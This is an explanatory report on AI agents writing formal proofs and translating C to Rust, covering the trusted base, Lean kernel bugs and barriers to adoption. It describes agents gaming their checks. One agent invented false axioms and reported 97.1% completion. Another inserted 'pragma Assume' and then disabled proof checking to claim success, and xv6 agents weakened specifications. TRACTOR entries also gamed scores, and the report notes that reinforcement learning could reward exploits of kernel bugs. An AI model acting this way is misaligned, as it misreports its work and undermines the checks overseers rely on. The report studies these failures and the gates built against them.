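People wrote the conditions in SP1's theorems in good faith, but AI agents can also change what they have to prove in order to finish a task. Sun and colleagues document this best. Before CryptoProver's successful run on curve25519-dalek, an earlier version worked on the same library for 52.2 hours. Most of its rules were in the prompt, the agent's written instructions. The agent reported completing 97.1% of the verification.

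The researchers then audited the whole library by hand. They found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented, and 5 more that worked in their own module but broke proofs in others. Ten of the 11 axioms were false. The worst concerned a function that compresses a point on the curve into a string of bytes:

for every point P and every byte string s, s = compress(P)

The axiom implies that any two different strings s and t both equal compress(P), so s = t, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could use this axiom to prove any statement.

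The output the agent saw gave no sign of trouble, because Verus accepts axioms and the agent was checking one module at a time. Sun and colleagues traced the invented axioms to long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record and its work got worse. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45, so it had been capable of proving them without inventing axioms.

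The prompt had told the agent not to add axioms or break other modules. It had also told it not to change the specification, and for this rule alone a program outside the agent checked every round of work. That rule held through all 451 rounds, and the agent broke both of the others. This was a single campaign, but there is a simple reason to expect the result. Instructions make a bad action less likely without making it impossible. If the chance of inventing an axiom were only 1% in each round, the chance of at least one in 451 rounds would be

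1 − 0.99⁴⁵¹ ≈ 99%.

### Eight gates

Sun and colleagues concluded that each rule needs a "gate", a mechanical check that the agent can't get past by arguing. The final system has eight gates.

| Gate | What a round of work must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Admit count | It reduces the number of unproved statements in the module |
| Axiom drift | It adds no axiom to those present at the start |
| Specification drift | The specification is identical, byte for byte, to the one at the start |
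| Sibling check | Every file the agent edited still verifies, as does the surrounding part of the library |
| Tooling drift | The verifier's settings and the checking programs are unchanged |
| Git recovery | The agent ran no command that reads source code from the project's history, where the human proof might be |
| Frozen edit | The agent changed no file that the researchers had marked as fixed |
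| Forbidden construct | It adds no command that makes Verus accept code or a statement without proof |

An agent may find a way around a loose check. The axiom gate compares only the names of axioms, so an agent could keep an axiom's name and change its statement. The researchers closed this gap by freezing the files that contain axioms. They also keep the starting copies where the agent can't reach them, since otherwise it could edit both versions being compared.

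When the system detects a new axiom, a forbidden construct or a change to the tools, it ends the attempt and restores the last clean version. If the agent changes a specification, the system restores the files and lets it continue. The agent can also report an internal specification that it thinks is false, and the system accepts the report once a machine has checked a counterexample. Without this option, an agent with an impossible task could finish only by cheating. During the successful run, the agent corrected one of its own false specifications after such a counterexample.

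The team also tested several agents sharing a file. They divided 23 lemmas (intermediate theorems) among four groups, which proved 11 of them separately. When the team merged the results, some proofs relied on one another in a circle, and the final check rejected the file. Counting the separate successes would have overstated what the agents had proved.

Sun and colleagues concede that their gates block only the evasions they know about. Philipp's agent moved from one evasion to another. In his first attempt at ML-KEM, another encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, the agent couldn't prove some obligations. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a condition without proof, and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and banned it in the agent's instructions. The agent then marked many pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from the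 proof.

He didn't ban that setting automatically, because some code needs it, such as the part that communicates with the network. A compromise could work like the forbidden-construct gate, which counts such constructs and fails any round that adds one. A person could approve the necessary exceptions once, and a program could reject any others.

### What lies underneath a verified program

Even when the specification is right and the agent has been honest, the proof depends on software that nobody has proved correct. For example, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to attack a verified Lean version of zlib, after removing the theorems and documentation in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. The agent used fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs. After 105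 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, and on a 64-bit machine a number that reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23.

The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes and copies the file's contents into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if its header gives the enormous size. The flaw affected every version of Lean released by then.

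The number reached the runtime unchecked because nobody had verified the part of the program that reads ZIP archives. A header that gave a size of several exabytes, not large enough to wrap round, crashed the program by exhausting its memory. The crash came from a missing specification and the overflow from a false assumption about the runtime, but checking the size in the header would have prevented both.

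Researchers found the same pattern before AI wrote any proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three systems in which several computers cooperate under a verified protocol. It reported 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none in the protocols. The kirancodes.me post cites a similar result from 2011, when researchers tested the CompCert compiler and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Proofs seem to work very well where people apply them, so the remaining bugs are mostly in unverified code or where it meets verified code.

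### Compilers, timing and the processor

Philipp's proofs are about Ada source code, but the processor runs machine code produced by GNAT, an unverified compiler. If GNAT translates the source incorrectly, the program can fail even though the proof is correct.

A compiler can also introduce a timing leak without making any mistake. Suppose a program must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. A branch on the bit could leak it through timing, as in de Moura's example. Cryptographers therefore compute

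y XOR (mask AND (x XOR y))

where mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros otherwise. XOR and AND are operations on individual bits, and the processor does the same steps in either case. But an optimising compiler may recognise that the expression chooses between x and y, and replace it with a branch. The output is still right, so a theorem about outputs still holds. Even a proof that the source code runs in constant time wouldn't cover the compiled program. Philipp's timing tools examine the program as it runs, so they can catch a leak that the compiler added.

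Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid trusting the compiler by proving theorems about xv6's machine code, but this makes their result depend more heavily on the model of the processor. They found a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates it into Lean. SP1's proofs use the same model as their standard and also rely on a translation into Lean, so an error in either can affect several projects.

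Kaashoek and Zeldovich also assume a model of shared memory in which each core's writes reach it in the order the core made them, although another core may read them out of order. This matters when one core writes a message and then sets a flag to announce it. The RISC-V standard allows chips on which the flag can reach shared memory before the message, unless the program includes an instruction that prevents it. xv6 might still work on such a chip, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does.

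Sometimes everyone's model of the processor is wrong. Processors run some instructions early, on a guess, and this can leave traces of secret data in the cache. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018, exploit this behaviour. Coopersmith (2026) points out in a mailing-list post, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, that formal proofs did not protect against these attacks because processors did not behave as the models assumed.

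### The Lean kernel bugs of July 2026

The kernel of a proof assistant is supposed to be the safest part of the trusted base, because it is small and many people have examined it. In July 2026, people working with AI found two bugs in Lean's kernel that let it accept false theorems. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, fixed the first on 22 July. Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where more direct ways to cheat already existed.

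The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a sequence of whole numbers. Lean accepted it and reported that it used no axioms. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of his report, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) announced the corrected version the same day.

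The Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the fault to a missing check. Lean users can define new types of object, and one definition can contain another. The kernel handled such nested definitions in steps:

1. It replaced the inner definition with a simplified copy and checked the copy.
2. If a parameter of the inner definition played no part in the copy, it dropped out, so the kernel never checked it.
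3. Kumar's proof hid a meaningless expression in that place, one that treated an object of one type as if it were another.
4. With that expression accepted, a proof of any statement could follow.

Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the bad expression, so the proof used a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel. Nobody is likely to do this by accident, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever the kernel accepts, so a model that found such a trick in training could earn full reward for any theorem, true or false. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura's reaction to the bug: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

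Brossard's security advisory includes a proof that 0 = 1, which passes Lean's own recheck and which Lean reports as using no axioms. He warns that somebody could hide such a trick in a package that other Lean projects import, and he advises organisations that use Lean for critical software to recheck their old proofs on the corrected kernel. Lean FRO's release notes show that a stable release with the fix came out five days before his advisory of 2 August, which stated that there was none.

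Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but a different bug let the expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, and the proof passed only the older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

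Flaws outside the kernel can mislead people too. In September, days after Anthropic announced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny bogus proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the bogus proof exploited a flaw in a function that cuts up strings of text, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. In November, Sutherland used version 4.33.1 to compile the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He also ran the exported proof through independently written kernels, which gives stronger evidence than compiling alone. One of them, nanoda, doesn't rely on Lean's own string code.

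### What each remedy catches

The natural defence against a false proof is to check it with more kernels. Lean's developers concluded from the July bug that independent checking still works, because the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs in two programs. Their conclusion holds only if the programs are independent.

*Lean4Lean* (2026) describes a checker written in Lean so that its developers can prove theorems about it. Part of the checker was a direct translation of the official kernel's code, and it also had the July bug.

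Lean FRO plans to make rechecking routine. Its roadmap includes one command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and another that uses every kernel shipped with Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs the same test proofs through checkers written in languages including Rust, Haskell and TeX, and one of those proofs comes from the July bug. This checking needs only computer time. But every kernel would have accepted the proofs about Philipp's SSH program, because those proofs were correct.

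Proofs about machine code remove the compiler from the trusted base. For xv6, they also remove the linker and the program that builds the disk image. But the theorem applies only to one particular file of machine code. If a new version of the compiler produces different instructions, someone has to repair the proof, though agents may make that easy. A verified compiler such as CompCert needs only one proof for all the programs it translates, but its users still have to trust its unverified parts.

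Tests written by outsiders caught the errors in the SSH program, FrodoKEM and SP1. This is a strong reason to run such tests on proved software, and they take little effort to run. The pattern is partly a selection effect, because an error that escaped both the proofs and the tests would not be on the list. These tests work best for software that follows a public standard, since a new program has no established implementation like OpenSSH to compare it with. They can also miss rare faults.

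When no standard contains a requirement, people have to read the specification to check that it states the requirement correctly. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 23 hours for the researchers' definitions behind xv6's console theorem and 106 hours for the RISC-V model. Planting known bugs in the program, as the AlphaProof Code team did with Signal's library, helps by showing whether the specification rules them out.

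Projects can share the work of reviewing a hardware model, which makes up more than 80% of the reading here. But one overlooked error then affects all of them, and the official RISC-V model still had a bug when Kaashoek and Zeldovich began to use it.

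## Translating old C and C++ code into memory-safe and verified code

Translating an old program makes the specification easier to write, because the old program already shows how the new one should behave. Much of the software in operating systems, aircraft and encryption libraries is in C or C++, languages that let a program read and write memory it shouldn't. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) attribute up to 70% of high-severity security flaws to memory errors. They are Intel researchers who build a tool that translates C into Rust.

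Rust's compiler prevents most of these errors by enforcing rules about memory. At any moment, a program may hold either one reference that can change a value or any number of references that can only read it. Code that has to break the rules, for example to control hardware or call a C library, goes in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler suspends some of its checks.

A good translation to Rust has to be both memory-safe and equivalent to the old program. Moving a program to Rust doesn't show that it still does what it used to do. For example, a Rust program that rejects every input has no memory errors, but it is useless. A line-by-line copy in unsafe Rust may behave exactly like the C program, but it will keep the original's security holes. Most of the research so far is on C. C++ is harder to translate because it has features, such as exceptions and class inheritance, that Rust lacks.

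### What equivalence means

Let D be the set of inputs for which the C program has defined behaviour, meaning that the C standard limits what may happen. A Rust translation is equivalent to the C program if

for every input x in D, Rust(x) = C(x)

The result includes everything that a user or another program can observe, such as the output, the error code and any changes to files. Memory safety is a separate statement, and it covers every input:

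for every input x, Rust(x) makes no invalid memory access

Suppose a C program copies a name into a space with room for 15 characters without checking the length. A 40-character name overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The C standard calls this undefined behaviour and lets the compiled program do anything, so a translation has no correct result to preserve. A Rust version that stops with an error on the long name satisfies both statements.

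Undefined behaviour makes equivalence hard to prove because nobody gives the translator the set D. Working out which inputs belong in D requires knowing which ones cause an overflow anywhere in the program, which amounts to finding the bugs. A theorem that leaves out too many inputs will miss real differences, as the one about SP1's JALR instruction did.

The same C code can also behave in two ways. One example is the test x + 1 > x, where x is a signed 32-bit integer. When x is 2,147,483,647, the largest possible value, adding 1 on a typical processor gives −2,147,483,648, so the test is false. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so a compiler may assume it never happens and replace the test with "true". The C standard allows both results, and users may depend on either.

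In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) compare translations with the C program as compiled by the LLVM tools, instead of with the C standard. Their rule is "C means what LLVM does". Their automatic scoring still skips tests known to trigger undefined behaviour. They haven't decided whether a translator should preserve such behaviour or stop with an error, but they consider a silent change the most dangerous choice.

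### From fixed rules to AI agents

The oldest approach translates each construct in the C code by fixed rules. The best-known tool is C2Rust, from the companies Immunant and Galois. Suppose a C function moves money between two accounts and receives a pointer (a memory address) to each. C allows both pointers to point to the same account, while Rust forbids two references that can both change one value. C2Rust can't determine whether any caller ever passes the same account twice, so it keeps the C-style pointers and marks the function as unsafe.

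*ORBIT* (2026) compares C2Rust with a tool whose AI agents translate a program piece by piece, in order of dependency. It tests both on 24 programs of 213 to 3,621 lines from CRUST-Bench, a collection of 100 C projects for which Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote safe Rust interfaces and tests. C2Rust's output compiled for 15 programs and passed all the tests for 5, and on average 69.6% of its lines were unsafe. The agents' output compiled for all 24 and passed for 22, with about 0.1% of lines unsafe. The comparison comes from the agent tool's developers and leaves out multithreaded programs, but the gap is too large for these limitations to explain.

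A translation can pass its tests and still be incomplete, though. When the same researchers gave a model a whole pattern-matching program in one prompt, the result compiled and passed its tests, but the model had fully translated only 64% of the functions and had written 12 tests in place of the original's roughly 450.

Some of the agents' mistakes came from small differences between the two languages' libraries. C's power function converts 32-bit numbers to 64 bits before calculating, while the Rust function the agent chose works in 32 bits, so some results differed slightly. In another program, C's output function stopped at the first zero byte, but the Rust replacement printed everything. Both Rust functions look like natural replacements, so a reviewer could easily miss the differences.

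### TRACTOR's results

The largest public effort is TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It aims to produce code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*). DARPA funds several teams, including a group of four universities with a $5 million award (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results.

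Its first set of tests had 150 C programs, none of which reserved memory while running. Six teams passed 82.2% of them on average, with a range from 48.0% to 98.7%, as *ORBIT* reports. The second set has harder programs that reserve and release memory by hand or reach the same data by several routes. Arvinte and Cornelius, whose group is one of the teams, published their own results on its 80 projects in August 2026:

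| Model | Projects passing every test, first attempt | Projects passing every test, with test results as feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 70 |

With feedback, Claude's translations passed 99.4% of the individual tests, but 5 of the 80 projects still failed at least one. Some projects have only one test, so a pass can be weak evidence of correctness. Okhravi and colleagues say that TRACTOR measures correctness by testing and does not claim to prove it.

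They also found ways to game the scores. One team's translation contained a safe Rust function, but the unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it never did and handled all the work itself. Other translations switched off automatic code-quality warnings for whole projects, which made the code look cleaner than it was.

Better tests are getting cheaper. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 of the C libraries. The tests exercised 88% of the code's branches on average and cost about $13 a library. When the translator used them as feedback, they worked as well as tests written by experts.

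In their largest translation, they converted a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, from about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust. They used no tests, so the compiler was the only check. The translated program compiled and had no unsafe code, but the command `git blame` crashed at once. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of the contents stored there. Several functions that handle files were also empty placeholders. A developer and an AI agent repaired the program in 8 hours for about $6.50 in model fees, and `git blame` then gave exactly the right output on Git's own code. That result covers only one command on one project.

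### A video buffer of zero bytes

The company Runtime Verification took a small piece of the Linux kernel through the whole process, as Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, recounts. The code reads the description that a USB camera sends of its own video formats. It had a serious memory error in 2008 and another in 2024, which attackers used to unlock phones. The team, with AI help at every step, worked like this:

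1. They copied the C code out of the kernel unchanged.
2. They rewrote it in safe Rust.
3. They used a fuzzer to send the same inputs to both versions and compare the results.
4. They translated the Rust into Lean and began proving theorems about it.

The fuzzer found a disagreement about the size of the memory buffer for one video frame. The kernel calculates this in bytes as

bits per pixel × width × height ÷ 8

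All three numbers come from the camera, and the multiplication uses 32-bit arithmetic. Suppose a faulty or malicious camera reports 32 bits per pixel, a width of 16,384 and a height of 8,192. The product is

32 × 16,384 × 8,192 = 2⁵ × 2¹⁴ × 2¹³ = 2³²

This wraps around to 0, like the overflow in Lean's runtime, so the kernel records a size of zero for a frame that needs 536,870,912 bytes. With a height of 8,200, it would record 524,288 bytes for a frame that needs about 537 million.

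The two versions disagreed because the team had compiled the C code without a setting that Linux uses to make signed overflow wrap round. Without it, signed overflow is undefined, and the compiler had optimised the calculation differently. So these inputs are outside D under the C standard but inside it under the kernel's rules. Once the team turned the setting on, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 inputs the fuzzer tried.

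The two versions agreed on the wrong answer, so a proof of equivalence would have succeeded and the bug would have remained in the Rust version. The team noticed it only because the earlier mismatch led them to look at the number itself. The bug doesn't let an attacker overwrite memory, because the kernel limits each copy to the memory it actually reserved. But a size of zero makes the video setup fail, which can crash a kernel set to treat warnings as fatal. Another developer had reported the problem ten days earlier, and Klaus went on to submit patches that also cover a case his fix had missed.

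The 2024 flaw arose because the code goes through the camera's description twice, first to count the entries and reserve memory for them, then to write them, and it could write more than it had counted. The team has proved in Lean that the count in the Rust version is never too low. It has also proved that the Rust code never has undefined behaviour, though most of that follows from using safe Rust. It has not finished proving that valid input never makes the program stop with an error. An AI prover found a counterexample to the team's first version of the counting theorem.

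### Proving that two programs agree

None of these projects has proved a translation equivalent to its C original. Such a proof needs mathematical models of both languages and a rule for when the two programs' memory matches. For example, if the C program stores numbers in a linked list and the Rust program stores them in an array, the rule could be that the list and the array hold the same numbers in the same order. The proof then shows that the rule holds at the start and still holds after each pair of corresponding steps.

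An easier option is to leave the C code out and prove that the Rust meets a specification. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, did this for pieces of cryptographic software. AI provers handled routine steps, such as following each branch of a function, but people still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants. The method doesn't cover unsafe Rust, and it requires trusting the program that translates Rust into Lean. It works well for cryptography, where mathematical definitions can serve as specifications. Most old C code has no such definitions, and the program itself is the most complete description of what it should do.

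### What unsafe Rust leaves open

Even a program with no unsafe code of its own usually depends on some in Rust's standard library. The library has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 safe ones that use unsafe code internally. A typical unsafe function returns the i-th item of a list without checking that the list is long enough. It is safe only if

i < length of the list

Programmers usually write such conditions in comments, which the compiler can't check. To verify the function, we have to prove that it is safe whenever the condition holds and that every caller meets the condition.

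*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues) describes a public contest, begun in November 2024, to prove that the library has no undefined behaviour. In the first fifteen months, contributors wrote 725 proof set-ups by hand for the tool Kani, and progress levelled off. The organisers then built a program that generates set-ups. Each one calls a function with symbolic inputs, which stand for all possible values, and Kani looks for any path that leads to an error.

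The program produced 16,748 set-ups, of which 11,970 passed. Most of these are for ordinary functions that were likely to be safe anyway. Only 806 are for unsafe functions, and only 184 of those have a formal statement of the conditions callers must meet. Including handwritten proofs, the campaign has checked 989 functions against formal contracts, about 3% of the library's 33,955.

Reassuringly, the campaign found no new memory-safety holes in the heavily tested library. It did find missing "unsafe" labels, incorrect safety comments and wrong results from some special processor instructions. But Kani doesn't check whether code breaks Rust's rules about references to the same memory, or whether two threads can change the same data at once. Nobody has yet completed the contest's two challenges on code shared between threads. The automatic program also skipped 9,635 functions that work on many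 types of data, because it can't choose the types itself.

"Memory-safe" means that a program is free of memory errors as long as the compiler and all the unsafe code it depends on are correct. That is much less to trust than millions of lines of C.

### Rewriting at scale

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to move 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030, with $100 million from the US government. The think tank IFP, which published the proposal, argues that the market won't do this because many critical libraries have almost no money for security. Finding the $100 million is one of the project's challenges, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article.

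The budget comes to $1 a line. Translating the libgit2 program cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or roughly $2,500 in total, which is 2 cents a line. One careful reading of the result costs 56 cents a line, more than half the budget, if the reader covers 200 lines an hour and costs $200,000 for a working year of 1,800 hours.

A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". By the same arithmetic, that engineer would need nearly three years just to read the code. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise a huge code base in months. Microsoft later described the plan as long-term research, according to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*.

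Some projects already translate code faster than a person can read it. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, with no proof that the two versions behave the same way. Reading the code once in that time would have taken about 30 people working full-time.

Agents built by Asari AI, a San Francisco start-up, translated four C libraries, one of them used in spacecraft, into safe Rust. IBTimes UK's *The Other Half of the AI Boom* reports that the company worked with an independent evaluator to verify the code against European Space Agency standards. The article is promotional and doesn't name the evaluator or the specific standards. The method it describes is testing, in which the agents translate the tests along with the program and compare every result. The code is public, so others can check it.

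The article also says that the company accepts a translation only when it behaves exactly like the C code, and that the agents fixed bugs nobody had noticed for years. These claims conflict, because fixing a bug changes the program's behavior on the inputs that trigger it. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are improvements, which an equivalence check can't do.

### Whether a rewrite adds more errors than it removes

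Many engineers distrust rewrites because old code has survived years of use, and a new version can bring back bugs fixed long ago. The `git blame` crash is one such bug, and no memory-safety check would catch it. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that newer tools also introduce risks of crashes, slower code and threading problems. None of the tools consistently matched human translations, though those had faults too.

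Suppose an old program has 100 serious flaws left, 70 of which are memory errors, and translating it removes all 70 but keeps the other 30. The translation then reduces the total as long as it adds fewer than 70 new serious flaws. A careful translation can easily stay below that number, but 70% is the upper end of the estimate, and a well-tested library may have far fewer memory errors left.

Supporters also point out that the new errors tend to do less harm. The Runtime Verification team tested this by putting the 2024 flaw back into both versions. On the same input, the C code wrote outside its memory, which an attacker can use to take over a device, while the Rust code stopped with an error. But this applies only to errors that Rust detects, and a mistranslated password check can let intruders in without breaking any memory rule.

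The old program also makes many translation errors easier to find, because its output is the expected result for any input a fuzzer generates. Teams can replace one component at a time and keep the rest in C, starting with code that reads untrusted data, where memory errors are most dangerous. This requires some unsafe Rust at the boundary between the two languages.

For some software, such as a flight controller, stopping with an error is a disaster. Its owner may do better to keep the C code and prove that it is memory-safe, as agents have begun to do for liblzma. That takes more proof work than safe Rust does, but the program behaves as before.

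## Why organisations pass over verified software even when proofs are cheap

The owner of a flight controller might turn down a proof even if AI agents could write it for a few hundred dollars. Somebody would still have to state what the controller must do, update the proof when the code changed, and persuade customers or regulators that the proof was worth having. Cheap proofs make some of these jobs much easier but barely help with others.

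Most of the direct evidence comes from interviews. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove software correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. These are some of the difficulties they counted:

| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| The work needs a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Explaining results to non-experts is hard | 15 |
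| Completing the proof is one of the hardest parts | 12 |
| Proofs need upkeep as the code changes | 12 |
| Verification works only where requirements are clear | 11 |
| The tool couldn't handle some feature of the language, so they changed their code | 9 |

An AI system that writes proofs directly helps complete them and may help maintain them. The counts show how often interviewees mentioned a problem, not how much it matters. All the interviewees had chosen to work with verification, so the sample excludes organisations that considered it and decided against it. More than half of the interviewees build verification tools. The interviews also took place before the large AI-written proofs of 2026, though eight interviewees already expected AI to help.

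An earlier survey of experts supports the same conclusion. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) lists the survey's top barriers as engineers' lack of training, academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, poor integration with industrial design, and a steep learning curve, but not the labour of writing proofs.

### Requirements that nobody has written down

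Suppose a billing program rounds half-cents down because a contract with one large customer requires it, and the only record of this is an email from 2009. Being better at proofs doesn't help an agent decide what the program's specification should say. If the agent writes the specification from the code, it will treat the rounding as a requirement, along with every bug. If it works from ordinary accounting rules, it will change the rounding and break the contract.

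*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the requirements for most established software are scattered through emails, issue reports and social media posts, and that even the people who run the software may not know everything it is supposed to do.

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on verified systems, replied in a comment on the essay that this will matter less over time. His example is the control software of an old nuclear plant whose designers have retired. He would expect AI to redesign the whole plant around a simpler requirement, producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the designers' intentions for one component. Another commenter gave a more immediate example. It may be impossible to specify all of Linux, but it is easy to require that no sandboxed program can write to a file outside its sandbox. Everything beneath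 that requirement becomes internal, so a weak specification there would show up in the main proof, as in CryptoProver.

This is a good answer for security limits, but it doesn't help with the billing program, because the rounding rule is part of what the customer sees and widening the boundary won't remove it. Chlipala's nuclear plant example is also a prediction about AI systems that don't exist yet.

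Some evidence suggests that AI makes specifications easier to write for people who already know roughly what they want. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification for xv6, they asked an agent to prove it, expecting it to fail. The places where the proof broke showed them which cases they had missed. Human labour would have been too expensive for this kind of experiment. But the agents needed supervision, because early in the project, when specifications and proofs shared a file, they often weakened a specification to make the proof easier.

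This barrier doesn't seem to depend on proofs, since users of TLA+, the modelling language that Wayne used, face it even though most of them never write one. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) found that use of TLA+ has grown strongly since 2015, especially in cloud companies, but that the learning curve and the difficulty of deciding what to leave out of a model still hold it back.

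### Keeping a proof working

A proof often depends on how a program is written as well as on what it does. Suppose a proof about a function f begins by replacing f with its definition. A programmer then tidies the code by moving the whole definition into a new function g, so that f just calls g. The program behaves as before, but the proof's first step now produces a call to g instead of the calculation, so the next step fails.

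Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often proofs break when code is refactored. They made 458 changes to small Lean programs, used Lean to verify that each new version gave the same results as the old one, and then reran the original proofs. When the change moved code into a new function, an average of 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs written by three specialised AI models.

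Most of the breaks were minor. Changing one name in the proof repaired 51 of the 54 broken human-written proofs that Mandiga and Li could test this way, and 58 of the 85 AI-written ones. But the programs were very short, and larger programs have more places where a proof can break.

The xv6 project gives the best figures for a complete system. Almost any change to the source moves machine-code addresses that the proofs mention. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs to new source code 26 times, and could time 25 of the updates:

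- The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts.
- The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new source added a check and the specification had to change with it.
- All 25 together took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project.

AI has made it practical to maintain proofs about machine code that need repair after every recompilation, work few human engineers would agree to do. The figures still make the method look a little better than it is, because the people directing the repairs had designed the proofs and most of the changes to xv6 were small fixes. A commercial product also gains features, which need new specifications, and the researchers found that changing specifications was the slowest part of the project. Updating the hardware model to fix one bug took 10.9 hours, partly because other changes came with it.

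Proofs can also stop passing when the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes some memory-copying routines that Ochem had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier, but the proof no longer passed with the latest prover. New versions of a prover search in a different order, so they can run out of time on a formula that an older version could handle. Ochem knew how to fix the proof but put it off for years, because he couldn't justify spending several days on code he already knew was right. An agent fixed it in about an hour, with a few hints from him.

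This is one small example, and Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK. The example is still convincing because the work was easy to describe, a machine could check every step, and only cost had kept it from being done. The old code's annotations also recorded the original reasoning, which gave the agent a lot to work from.

Code in which several threads share data is harder to verify. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of the proofs from four open-source Verus projects and asked agents to restore them without changing the code or its specifications. Given 20 minutes per task, the agents filled 75–85% of single gaps, but succeeded on only 29–47% of tasks that required filling every gap in a module.

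The modules have a little over four gaps each on average. If an agent fills any one gap 80% of the time, its chance of filling four is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

So the drop is about what we'd expect even if the gaps were unrelated. After a large change, an expert would have to finish the modules the agents left unproved. More time might help, since the xv6 agents often worked for hours.

### Apple's library and the fear of slower updates

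Managers may worry that urgent fixes will be delayed if every change needs a new proof. Apple had reason to share this concern when it verified parts of corecrypto, the encryption library on more than 2.5 billion of its devices. In *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026), Apple lists rapid change among its requirements, along with support for C and the ARM64 assembly language of its chips.

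Most existing tools failed to meet these requirements. Some couldn't handle ARM64, some checked only one language at a time, and others would have required new developer tools wherever Apple used the library. So Apple built its own process for two encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers:

1. Engineers translated the C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing algorithms, and a tool called SAW proved that the two matched.
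2. A new translator, which Galois built to Apple's specification, turned the Cryptol into Isabelle.
3. Engineers translated the official standard into Isabelle by hand and proved that the two Isabelle versions agreed. This took more than 50,000 proof steps.
4. For each fast routine in ARM64, they proved that it does the same as the C routine it replaces.

This structure limits upkeep because a faster ARM64 routine needs a new proof only for the comparison with its C counterpart. Apple says it can therefore "rapidly evolve and optimize" the verified code. It gives no update times from before or after verification, so the claim rests on Apple's word, but the library also provides no evidence that verification slows updates.

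Apple had already made what it calls a "tremendous investment of time and deep expertise". The proofs revealed that an early version of one method lacked a step, an omission that could occasionally have produced wrong output that existing tests would have missed. Few organisations could commission their own translator to get this benefit.

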